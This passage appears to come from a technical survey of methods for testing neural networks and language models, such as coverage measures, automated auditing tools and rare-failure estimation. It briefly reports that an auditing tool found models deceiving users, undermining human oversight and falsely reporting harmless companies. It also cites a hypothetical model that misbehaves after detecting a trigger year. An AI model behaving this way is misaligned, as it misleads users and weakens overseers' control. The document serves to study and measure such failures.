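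A tester could apply either method to problems with numerical features, such as the width and height of a maze. But adaptive mesh refinement would miss a failure that occurs only on a narrow range of mazes between the corners and the centre of a box, because it would get normal results at the points it tested and fill in the whole box from them. Best and colleagues smoothed their maps by averaging each point with its neighbours, which removes noise but could also hide an isolated failure.

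### Mapping what a model can do

A model that matches human data at its best settings may produce very different results at others. In *Global Model Analysis by Parameter Space Partitioning*, Pitt, Kim and colleagues (2006) set out to find all the results a model can produce. The modeller first decides which differences between results matter. If an experiment compares reaction times in three conditions, the order from fastest to slowest may be enough. There are 13 possible orders, counting ties, and each is a pattern.

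The program starts with settings that produce some pattern and takes a small random step. If the new settings produce the same pattern, it moves there; otherwise it stays put. After many steps, the points it has visited are spread evenly over the area that produces the pattern, so it can estimate the area's size. Whenever a step reaches a new pattern, the program starts another search there. It therefore spends about as much time on small areas as on large ones. In an artificial space with ten settings and 100 hidden areas, the program found all 100 in nine minutes, while random search found about 23 in the same time.

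Pitt and colleagues used this method to compare two connectionist models of speech perception. In TRACE, knowledge of words feeds back to the units that detect speech sounds. In Merge, this knowledge affects only a later decision stage, which identifies the sound. They compared the models on an experiment in which people heard spliced recordings, such as the start of "jog" joined to the end of "job". Listeners identified the last sound or said whether they had heard a word. Each of the six recordings had four possible answers about the sound and three about the word, so there are 12^6, or nearly three million, possible patterns of answers.

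Under a lenient rule for reading an answer from the units' activity, TRACE could produce 23 patterns and Merge 51, and both could produce the human one. Under a stricter rule, the numbers fell to 7 and 26, and only TRACE could produce the human pattern. But *An MCMC-Based Method of Comparing Connectionist Models in Cognitive Science*, an earlier analysis by Kim, Navarro and colleagues, set the strict rule's thresholds for words differently, and both models could produce the human pattern. Merge produced more patterns than TRACE every time, so that finding is more secure than the one about which model can produce the human pattern.

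The sizes of the areas also revealed a common failure, in which the models tended to call every recording a nonword. Under the lenient rule, this pattern took up 58% of the settings that gave TRACE a valid pattern and 28% of those for Merge, while the human pattern took up 27% and 6.8%. A modeller who looked only at the best settings would not have known how common this error was in both models.

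Others have since used the method to look for outright failure. For example, *A neurocomputational theory of how explicit learning bootstraps early procedural learning* used simulations to test whether each of several models could learn at all, because failure at one group of settings would not prove that a model was incapable of learning.

In *Developing and Evaluating Cognitive Architectures with Behavioural Tests*, Lane and Gobet recommend two kinds of test to help separate faults in a theory from faults in the program that implements it. Process tests check that the program carries out each step as the theory describes, such as a change to a connection strength. Canonical results are known findings about people that the whole program should reproduce. Process tests can catch a mistake in one step even when the program reproduces those findings. They can't show what a network has learned,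 because the theory specifies how connection strengths change but not what their final values should be.

Lane and Gobet also used canonical results to guide a search. They evolved settings for four theories of how people categorize things, using data from human experiments. The search kept any model that no other model beat on every test. The models it found routinely fitted the data 40% better than published models with hand-chosen settings, so some apparent failures of a theory may come from badly chosen settings. The records of the search also showed which settings mattered for which test. In the connectionist models, the response-time setting almost completely determined how well they matched human timing. Most other settings had only weak effects individually, because they worked in combination.

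### Evolving problems

*Problem Evolution* (Gordon and Einziger-Lowicz, 2006) kept the system fixed and evolved the problems. Each problem was a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels. A small network had to learn each pixel's colour from its coordinates, and it solved the problem if it got all 400 pixels right. The aim was to find the most complex image the network could learn.

The method needs a measure of complexity, and Gordon and Einziger-Lowicz used the variety of small patterns in the image. In one dimension, the string 010101 contains both possible one-digit patterns, but only two of the four possible two-digit patterns (01 and 10). It contains two of the four three-digit patterns that could fit in a string of that length, and two of the three four-digit ones. The longer patterns are as varied as they can be. Its complexity is the product of these fractions:

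1 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.167.

The search began with 100 simple images that the network could learn. In each generation, the program combined and mutated images to make two new ones. A new image replaced the least complex one in the population if it was more complex and not a duplicate, and if the network could learn all of it. The search stopped after 100 generations without a change.

A network with one hidden layer of two units reached a complexity of 0.00008, and one with 16 units reached 0.178. The arrangement of the units also mattered. Among networks with about 30 connections, one with hidden layers of four and three units reached 0.155, while one with layers of two and six reached only 0.003.

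These scores are lower bounds, because the search can get stuck at an image that no small change improves, even if the network could learn a more complex one. Gordon and Einziger-Lowicz therefore ran the search three times for each of these arrangements and kept the best result. A high score also doesn't mean that the network can learn every simpler image. A tester looking for failures could reverse the search and evolve ever simpler problems that the system gets wrong.

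### Neuron coverage

A search also needs a way to decide which tests to build on when none has failed yet. Programmers often use code coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests have run, because a statement that no test has run could contain any mistake. Code coverage is little help with a network, which usually runs the same code on every input.

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a substitute called neuron coverage, which is the share of units whose activity exceeds a threshold on at least one test. In three networks that read handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images covered only 58%, 76% and 84% of the units. DeepXplore changed inputs both to raise this coverage and to make several networks disagree. If two networks give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so the tester can find failures without labelling the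 inputs.

Neuron coverage ignores combinations of units, as the onion network shows. Chimpanzees, gibbons and gorillas together turn on all six units, so three tests give 100% coverage. A cross between a chimpanzee and a gibbon would turn on the three shared units and both animals' own units. This adds nothing to the coverage, but the combination is new to the network, and the output is 0.57. In a large network, the number of combinations is astronomical, and a failure may depend on any of them.

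Some finer measures divide each unit's range of activity into sections and count how many the tests reach, or check for activity outside the range seen in training. Others are based on how units vary together. *DeepHunter* (2018) used such measures to guide fuzzing, in which a program repeatedly mutates inputs and keeps those that increase coverage. On one image classifier, it raised coverage of unusually high or low activity from 0.7% to 10.3%. A tester still needs to know whether increasing coverage helps find more failures.

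The evidence is mostly against using coverage to judge tests of neural networks. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found no useful relation between coverage and how well networks withstood small changes to their inputs. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) included an experiment on 200 test sets of 1,000 images, with varying shares of adversarial inputs (inputs altered slightly to make the network fail). Sets with more adversarial inputs tended to have lower coverage, with a rank correlation of −0.54. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage with the number of faults that tests revealed and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of that number.

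Coverage may still lead a search to failures that other methods miss. Gradient-based methods use a network's connection strengths to calculate which small changes to an input will increase the network's error fastest. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) confirmed an earlier finding that these methods are more effective than coverage-driven ones. But when they retrained networks using gradient-based methods, the defects that coverage-driven methods had uncovered remained.

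Most of these studies used image classifiers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested coverage measures on five language models, including comparatively small or old ones such as GPT-2. Inputs that caused errors increased coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise, so almost all of the gain came from the inputs being new. Guiding the search with coverage produced slightly more adversarial inputs, though the paper gives the increase as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another.

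Coverage did better as a measure of variety. It generally increased when a test set included more categories of input (in 30 of 33 combinations of model, task and measure) or a wider spread of inputs (in 26 of 33). Ren and colleagues therefore recommend coverage as a supplement to other methods, provided that the benefit justifies recording activity throughout a large model. A tester could use it to notice that 1,000 questions are near copies of one another, but not to conclude that the model has few faults.

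*RACC* (2026) argues that ordinary neuron coverage counts too many irrelevant units. Whether a language model gives a harmful answer depends largely on what the request means, and many units respond to other things. RACC instead measures coverage of the internal patterns most closely related to safety. This takes less computation and is better suited to looking for harmful answers, but it could miss a danger involving patterns the tester didn't include.

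### Using language models to search

Language models can write new problems, so the tester doesn't need a numerical description of the problem space. In *Automated Capability Discovery* (2025), Lu, Hu and Clune used one model as a "scientist" that proposes tasks and ways to score them. Another model, or a copy of the same one, attempts each task. The program keeps tasks that differ enough from earlier ones, and the scientist uses previous results to propose more. In trials on GPT, Claude and Llama models, this produced thousands of tasks, which the team grouped into dozens of areas of ability and failure. Human judges largely agreed with the automatic scores.

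Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, searches for bad behaviour. A tester describes a situation, and an auditor model acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and simulating any tools. If one approach doesn't work, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 descriptions and found cases where models were deceptive or undermined human oversight. Some models also tried to report a company's supposed wrongdoing when its actions were harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

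Anthropic's Bloom, released in December 2025, tests a model for a behaviour that the tester chooses, such as sycophancy. It defines what counts as an example, generates situations that might elicit the behaviour, runs the model in them and scores each rollout (one complete run of the model on one problem). The main result is the share of rollouts that score at least 7 out of 10. Anthropic compared scores from several judge models with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with people, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75, so the choice of judge can affect which rollouts count as failures.

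Bloom's result is a failure rate only for the situations that Bloom generated. If it generates more tempting situations, the rate may rise even though the model hasn't changed. The search also depends on the training data of the model that writes the problems. If that data didn't include a trade's slang, the model is unlikely to write a question in it, and the model being tested may have the same gap.

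### Why the number of failures is not a rate

Suppose a tester finds a rare question that the company's model gets wrong, then writes 100 variations on it, and the model gets 50 of them wrong. Rare questions make up 0.1% of use, so if the model fails on half of them, those failures affect one customer question in 2,000. Now suppose the tester got the same result with variations on a routine question. Routine questions make up 90% of use, so if the variations were typical of them, the model would be failing on at least 45% of all questions. The search finds 50 failures in both cases, and it would probably have found about 500 if the tester had written 1,000 variations.

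The number of times a search reaches the same failure doesn't measure how common that failure is, either. Pitt and colleagues ran their search program 200 times on a model of how people learn categories. It found 17 patterns in every run and another 183 in only some. They warned that how often a pattern turns up depends on the search program as well as the model, so they measured the size of each pattern's area separately.

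A search that finds no failures may have missed the regions where the system fails. If 1,000 randomly sampled tests all pass, the tester can put an upper limit on the overall failure rate. But a search that starts with a question about refunds and makes small changes to it could run 1,000 tests that are all about refunds. Passing those tests, or any number of similar ones, would reveal almost nothing about how the system handles other subjects.

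A tester can judge how much to trust a search that finds no faults by trying it on systems with known faults. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain kind of fault. If the search finds 90% of planted faults of that kind, finding nothing reduces the chance to 9%. If it finds only 36%, which was Domino's success rate on known weak regions, the chance falls only to 39%. Anthropic similarly tested Bloom on ten models that it had instructed to behave oddly, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from the ordinary model. But real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

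When a search finds failures, the tester can define a new region around them, draw fresh questions from it at random and measure the failure rate there. If failures are too rare to measure by random sampling, the tester can still estimate their rate from a biased search, but only if the tester knows how likely the search was to choose each test and corrects for it.

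## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

A model that fails once in 100,000 answers and gives 10 million answers a day will fail about 100 times a day. A tester who checks 1,000 answers has only a 1% chance of seeing a failure. If all 1,000 pass, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%, which would still allow 30,000 failures a day. The relative error of a rate estimated by counting failures is roughly one divided by the square root of the count, so measuring this rate to within 10% takes about 100 failures, or 10 million answers.

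A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 can arise in different ways. One question in 100,000 may always lead to a failure while the others never do, so the tester has to find that question. Or every question may lead to a failure once in 100,000 answers, because the model chooses its words partly by chance. The tester can then use any question but has to repeat it many times. Both kinds of failure become a problem under heavy use, because even tiny chances of failure add up over millions of questions.

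Most safety tests use many questions and check one answer to each. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead put 313 harmful requests to five open models repeatedly. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it generated 10,000 answers to each request, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes could account for some of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests.

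### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* to a certain question, and let *h*(*y*) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. Let *q*(*y*) be the probability of the same answer from a second model, called the proposal, which fails much more often. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*y*) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

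*f* = sum of *p*(*y*) × *h*(*y*) = sum of *q*(*y*) × [*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)] × *h*(*y*).

The last expression is an average over the proposal's answers, so the tester draws *n* answers from the proposal, gives each failure a weight of *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*), adds up the weights and divides by *n*. The weights are easy to calculate for a language model, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

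Suppose there are only two failing answers, A and B. The company's model gives A twice in a million answers and B eight times, so its failure rate is 1 in 100,000. The proposal gives A 10% of the time and B 5% of the time. Each A has a weight of 0.000002/0.1 = 0.00002, and each B has a weight of 0.000008/0.05 = 0.00016. A typical batch of 1,000 answers contains 100 As and 50 Bs, so the estimate is

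(100 × 0.00002 + 50 × 0.00016) / 1,000 = 0.00001,

which is correct. Its relative error is about 11%. Direct sampling would need about eight million answers to do as well.

If the proposal can produce every failure the model can, the method is unbiased, meaning that its average over many batches is the true rate. But the estimate from a single batch may be far off. If the proposal gave B only once in a million answers, a batch of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none, and the estimate would be a fifth of the true rate. In the rare batch with one B, that answer would have a weight of 8 and the estimate would be about 800 times too high. The ideal proposal gives only failing answers, in the same proportions as the model does. Every weight then equals the failure rate, but building such a proposal requires already knowing the rate.

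Angell and colleagues build their proposals by steering. They average a network's internal activity over safe examples and over unsafe ones, take the difference, and add a multiple of it to the activity while the model writes. This makes harmful answers more common but can also make them unlike the original model's answers, so the researchers use two methods to keep the proposal close to the original model. One mixes the proposal's token probabilities with the original's. The other steers only the first few tokens and lets the original model write the rest, so only those first tokens affect the weight, because both models assign the same probabilities after them. The researchers run a trial on 10% of the requests to decide how much of each method to use.

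With 500 to 1,000 answers per request, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples. The team estimates that this reduces the sampling needed by a factor of 10 to 20. The comparison excluded requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 direct samples, so it provides little evidence about the method's accuracy for rates far below 1 in 10,000.

The estimates also show that a model's rate of harmful answers can differ greatly between wordings of the same request. The team had a language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers was about one in a million, but for one rewording it was 19%. Even if the model never answered the other versions harmfully, its average rate over all 26 would be 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the rate for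 the original.

A tester can also favour unusual answers without steering the model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) multiply the probability of each complete answer by a factor that grows with a measured property of the answer. They cannot sample directly from the resulting distribution, so their program repeatedly cuts the current answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending and uses a fixed rule to accept or reject it. They used this method to study how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Each new answer differs only partly from the last, so a long run provides less information than the same number of independent answers.

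### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't need a proposal, but it does need a score *s* that rises as the system gets closer to failing. The tester sets levels *L*₁ to *L*₅, with failure at the last, and writes the failure rate as a product:

*f* = P(*s* ≥ *L*₁) × P(*s* ≥ *L*₂ given *s* ≥ *L*₁) × … × P(*s* ≥ *L*₅ given *s* ≥ *L*₄).

If each of these probabilities is 0.1, the failure rate is 1 in 100,000. The tester draws 1,000 samples, of which about 100 reach the first level. A program discards the rest, copies the survivors until there are 1,000 again, and changes the copies at random without letting any fall back below the level. About 100 of these reach the second level, and so on.

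Ideally, the 1,000 samples at each level are independent, and the relative variance of each estimated probability is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The five variances add up to about 0.045, and the square root of the sum gives a relative error of 21%. Direct sampling would need about 2.2 million samples for the same precision, compared with 5,000 here. The real saving is smaller, because copies of the same survivor resemble one another unless the program changes them a great deal.

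With language models, a program can do the splitting while the model is still writing. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) starts with *N* empty answers, each with a weight of 1/*N*. After the model adds some tokens to each answer, the program groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, which it can estimate from the network's internal activity. It resamples the answers so that every group has about the same number, and divides each group's total weight equally among its members.

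Suppose eight unfinished answers each have a weight of 1/8. Seven look harmless and one looks suspicious. The program keeps four of the harmless answers, raising the weight of each to 7/32, and replaces the suspicious one with four copies, each weighted 1/32. The model then continues all eight separately. If two of the suspicious copies end in failure and no other answer does, the estimated failure rate is 2/32, or about 6%.

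Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, but a poor grouping makes it less precise because the program copies answers that were never going to fail. The original model writes every token, so nobody has to build a proposal or worry that its failures are of the wrong kind. But splitting can only multiply a dangerous beginning that the model has already written. If the first few words decide whether an answer fails, and the dangerous ones come up once in a million answers, a run with 1,000 answers probably won't include any.

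### Rare inputs

The methods so far mostly concern random answers to a fixed question. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead studied small transformers that always choose the most probable next token, so only the input is random. They estimated how often a transformer would output a particular token when its input tokens were drawn at random from a known distribution. To check their estimates, they ran the transformers on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs.

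A failure that is rare on test inputs can become common when the inputs change, which partly motivated this work. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by Hilton, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

Two of Wu and Hilton's estimators use importance sampling on the inputs. One calculates how much each possible token at each position would raise the target token's logit, the number from which the network calculates the target's probability. It then samples each position independently, favoring tokens that raise the logit. The other changes an input step by step, so it can find tokens that raise the logit only in combination.

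Their other approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate the target's probability without finding an input that triggers it. In one version, quadratic logit decomposition, a program records the network's internal activity on random inputs and splits each record into two parts, one along a direction important for the target and one containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, so that a thousand inputs give a million combinations, and counts how often the result would produce the target. This works only if the two parts vary independently, which they may not do in a real network.

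Both approaches did better than random sampling, and importance sampling tended to do best. Wu and Hilton were still interested in activation extrapolation because it could lead to new ways of making failures rarer. Importance sampling mainly leads to the existing method of finding inputs that cause failures and training on them.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared these estimators again on target tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero, while quadratic logit decomposition usually overestimated the rate. The paper's own method applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal activity. It scores activity by the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the model outputs the target when the score is above zero.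 This method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It may also count patterns of activity that no actual text would produce.

### Forecasting from a test set to deployment

Even with a good estimate for each test question, a company has to allow for the worse questions that millions of customers will ask. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest questions in the test. Let *Q*(*n*) be the failure probability that one question in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maximums, suggests that for many distributions

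−log(−log *Q*(*n*))

should rise in a straight line with log *n* once *n* is large. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten riskiest questions in the test and extend it.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, one in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when *n* increases tenfold. If the line stays straight, it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 10,000 questions should then have a failure probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 questions would probably have shown no failures.

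The team tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models and between 100 and 1,000 test questions. The forecasts for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 questions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test questions, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the team's method.

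To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword rather than the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used their own risk estimates instead, and used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and, with a random split, most of the original requests would have had reworded versions in both groups.

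A forecast of this kind also assumes that the test questions and the customers' questions come from the same distribution. Even then, the test may miss a small group of very risky questions. If a deployment will include three such questions on average, there is a 95% chance that at least one will come up, but a test one-hundredth the size has a 97% chance of containing none. In that case, the ten riskiest test questions would all be ordinary ones, and the line through them would not account for the dangerous group. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) identifies this as a case where such forecasts fail, and proposes further training to make a model's rare failures easier to forecast. In two experiments, this training substantially improved the forecasts without making the models worse at their main tasks.

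### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Companies often fine-tune a model (train it further) to make a particular failure rarer, but the rarer the failure becomes, the harder its rate is to measure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses the fine-tuning itself to address this problem. In its main example, the model Qwen3-8B has to write code that checks whether two secret passwords match. An ordinary comparison may stop at the first difference, so the time it takes can reveal how much of a guess was right. The researchers fine-tuned the model to use a comparison that always takes the same time. In 2,000 rollouts, neither the original model nor the fine-tuned one would typically fail even once, so a tester couldn't tell whether the training had helped.

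The first step is to amplify the failure by running the effect of the training backwards. Let *p_M*(*u*) be the original model's probability for the next token *u*, and let *p_N*(*u*) be the fine-tuned model's. The amplified model uses probabilities proportional to

*p_M*(*u*) × (*p_M*(*u*)/*p_N*(*u*))^*α*.

At *α* = −1 this is the fine-tuned model, and at *α* = 0 it is the original. Above 0, it gives more probability to whatever the fine-tuning discouraged.

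Suppose a single token decides whether the code is secure. The original model picks the insecure token once in 1,000 times and the fine-tuned model once in 10,000. Each increase of 1 in *α* multiplies the odds of failure by about ten. The failure rate is about 1% at *α* = 1 and 9% at *α* = 2, but only 50% at *α* = 3, because it can't exceed 100%. On a logarithmic scale, the failure rate rises in a straight line at first and then levels off.

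The tester has to measure as far up the straight part as possible, and the second step is to find that point without judging any answers. At each of a range of values of *α*, the program draws 128 answers and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the amplified model from the original, which is the average of log(*p_α*(*y*)/*p_M*(*y*)) over the amplified model's answers. In the one-token example, the divergence levels off at log 1,000, or about 6.9, when nearly every answer fails, so the tester can calculate the original failure rate from the height of the plateau. With longer answers, amplification also changes the wording of both good and bad answers, so the plateau gives only a rough scale. The program uses that scale to convert the divergence at each *α* into an approximate failure rate, then picks the upper end of a stretch where the logarithm of this rate rises steadily. For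 the password code, this was *α* = 4.5.

In the third step, the tester draws 1,024 new answers at that value and has them judged. For the password code, 124 failed, or 12%. One rate isn't enough to draw a line, but the failures also supply the slope. The failure rate *P*(*α*) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm is

*P*′(*α*)/*P*(*α*) = sum over failing answers of [*p_α*(*y*)/*P*(*α*)] × (rate of change of log *p_α*(*y*)).

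The fraction in square brackets is the share of failures that take the form *y*. The slope is therefore the average rate of change over failures, and the tester can estimate it from the 124 failures in the batch. The program can calculate each failure's rate of change from the token probabilities it already has. If *α** is the chosen value and *S* is the slope, the estimated failure rate at any lower value *β* is *P*(*α**) × e^((*β* − *α**) × *S*).

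The one-token example shows why the location matters. The fine-tuned model's true rate is 1 in 10,000.

| Value of *α* | Failures expected in 1,024 answers | Estimate for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.04 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 93 | 1.7 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 513 | 50 in 10,000 |

These estimates leave out sampling error, which would be largest at *α* = 1 because so few failures occur there. At *α* = 3, the curve has already started to level off, so the line is much too shallow. ALE gives no estimate when more than half of the batch fails.

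The tester can also get a second estimate by reweighting the same 1,024 answers with importance sampling. This estimate doesn't require the line to be straight, but it does require the amplified model to produce the same failures as the fine-tuned one. ALE reports the estimate from the line and uses the importance-sampling estimate as a check.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared the estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates, some below 1 in 10,000. Thirty-seven of the estimates were within a factor of three of the counts. The table compares ALE with two kinds of reweighting. The pilot in the last row is a preliminary set of judged answers used to choose *α* by Angell and colleagues' criterion, but without their steering. An error of 1.36 means a typical estimate was too high or too low by a factor of 1.36.

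| Method | Typical error, 29 rates for short expressions | Typical error, 12 rates for whole functions | Answers judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE's line | 1.36 | 1.39 | 21,500 |
| Reweighting ALE's batch | 1.35 | 1.30 | 21,500 |
| Reweighting after a judged pilot | 1.19 | 1.42 | 76,800 |

ALE also had to generate about 48,000 answers that nobody judged, so it saves much more on judging than on running the model. Logit-path extrapolation, an earlier method by Pernice and Aranguri, also moves between a model and a less safe version, but it measures the failure rate at several points and fits a line through them. With 1,024 judged answers divided among four points, its typical error was 2.11, compared with 1.35 for ALE on the same 32 rates.

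Some errors were much larger than the typical ones. In one programming task, none of the fine-tuned model's failing programs appeared among the amplified failures. Reweighting gave about a hundredth of the true rate, while ALE's line was only 31% too high. When the amplified model produced nearly all the same failures, reweighting was usually more accurate, and ALE's line was once five times too high.

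In one file-conversion task, the amplified model's failures were very different from those counted directly in two fine-tuned versions. The program had to reject a malicious file. Every failing program in the direct counts loaded the file safely but mishandled the resulting error, so it failed the benchmark's security test without clearly being insecure. The amplified model rarely or never wrote such programs. ALE's estimate was 0.86 times the direct count for one version and 0.12 times for the other. The closer estimate may have been luck, since the slope came from different failures.

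There are other reasons for caution about the 37 out of 41. The comparison included only rates with at least five failures in the direct count, and a count of five is uncertain by a factor of two or three. The team had already made the direct counts for one case when it added the rule about batches in which most answers fail, and the rule excludes that case. Without the rule, the two estimates in that case would have been 11 and 71 times too high. A separate run with a stricter way of choosing *α* gave estimates for only 30 of 35 rates, all within a factor of three. All the tests used one model and short pieces of code.

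### Scoring the estimators

A comparison of estimators also depends on the error measure. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000. One estimator gives ten times that rate, another gives a tenth of it, and a third gives zero. The table shows their penalties under four measures. Penalties are comparable only within a row.

| Measure | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, in units of 10⁻¹⁰ | 81 | 0.81 | 1 |
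| Squared error of the base-10 logarithm | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 1.4 | 6.7 | Infinite |
| Shifted-power loss, balanced setting | 3.0 | 3.0 | About 3,400 |

Squared error is a poor choice for scoring estimates of very small failure rates, because an estimator that always returned zero would score well. Squared error on the logarithms penalises overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalises underestimates more. It is *f*/*f̂* − log(*f*/*f̂*) − 1, where *f* is the true rate and *f̂* is the estimate. The logarithmic and Itakura–Saito losses are infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest failures. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting each method's estimates, but the adjustment required knowing the true rates.

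Parulekar and Liu's shifted-power loss adds up the distance from the true rate at every value *t* between the true rate and the estimate, weighted by (*t* + *ε*)^(−*a*). They included the small constant *ε* to keep the penalty finite at zero. An exponent *a* of 1.5 penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally, and larger values penalise underestimates more. A further weight makes a tenfold error count about the same whether the true rate is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion.

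Which method did best depended on the exponent *a*. With *a* = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's splitting method did best on two of the three networks and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the third. With *a* = 2, quadratic logit decomposition beat it, because its estimates tend to be too high. That bias may suit a company deciding whether a model is safe to release, but it may not suit one choosing which of many suspected faults to investigate first.

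The true rates are uncertain too. An event with a rate of 1 in a billion should occur about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a relative error of 48%. Some of the apparent error for the rarest tokens therefore comes from the reference rates.

### What the tester needs to have

All these methods require somebody to define the failure first, so they can't replace a search for unknown kinds of failure. If the definition changes later, a tester who used weighted ensemble sampling can rescore the same answers and still get an unbiased estimate. A proposal steered toward the original kind of failure may rarely produce the new kind, and then the tester has to build another.

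ALE needs two versions of the model that split text into the same tokens, and the full list of next-token probabilities from both. The difference in their training must also have changed how often the failure occurs. Steering needs the model's weights and examples of the bad behaviour. Weighted ensemble sampling needs only one model, but the tester must be able to record the network's internal activity if answers are grouped by it. Developers and anyone testing an open model have all of this, but a customer who sees only the model's answers does not.

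That customer can still ask each question many times and extrapolate from the riskiest questions, as Jones and colleagues do. Asking 1,000 questions 1,000 times each means judging a million answers, and any question with a failure probability well below 1 in 1,000 will probably produce no failures.

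## Finding a fault when the parts compensate for one another

Once testers know how a system fails, and roughly how often, engineers can look for the cause. In an ordinary program, they can usually trace the failure to a line of code. But Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024) point out in *iNNspector* that an error in a neural network often has no definite connection to a source.

Engineers can still debug in the usual order, although every step is harder when working parts compensate for the faulty one. They reproduce the failure so that they can check later whether it is gone. They reduce the input to the shortest one that still causes the failure, and find out whether the fault lies in the network or in the software and hardware that run it. Then they locate the fault more exactly, repair it and test again.

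### Three modules that vote

Suppose three modules each answer a yes-or-no question, and the system gives the majority's answer. Each module is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The system is right if at least two modules are, which has a probability of

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 99.3%.

If one module breaks and starts guessing, the two sound modules are still both right on 90.25% of questions, and their two votes are a majority. They disagree on another 9.5%, where the broken module has the deciding vote and is right half the time, which adds 4.75%. The system is still right on 95.0% of questions, as often as a single sound module.

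| Questions | Share | Accuracy with all three sound | Accuracy with one guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other two modules agree | 90.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| The other two modules disagree | 9.5% | 95% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 99.3% | 95.0% |

All the damage is in the middle row, so tests should concentrate there. If a tester picks 20 questions at random, there is a 36% chance that the broken system answers all of them correctly. On 20 questions where the two working modules disagree, the broken system should get about ten wrong and an intact one about one. Finding those 20 requires putting about 210 questions to the modules, but a scorer needs to judge only the 20, because disagreements can be found without knowing the right answers.

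A tester who doesn't know which module is broken can also work it out from how often the modules disagree. The sound modules disagree with each other on 9.5% of questions, and each disagrees with the broken one on 50%. Testing only the questions where the broken module disagrees with a particular sound one would hide the fault, because the other sound module then decides the answer and the system is right 95% of the time.

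This is the simplest form of the masking that Waltz feared in 1987. Real modules rarely make independent mistakes, because they tend to get the same hard questions wrong. Most networks have no separate modules whose votes an engineer can read, so the engineer has to interfere with the network to find out what each part contributes. To do that, the engineer first has to be able to reproduce the failure.

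### Reproducing the failure

If a model's output is partly random and it fails on a question 5% of the time, an engineer has to run the question 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. After a repair, the engineer needs 59 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

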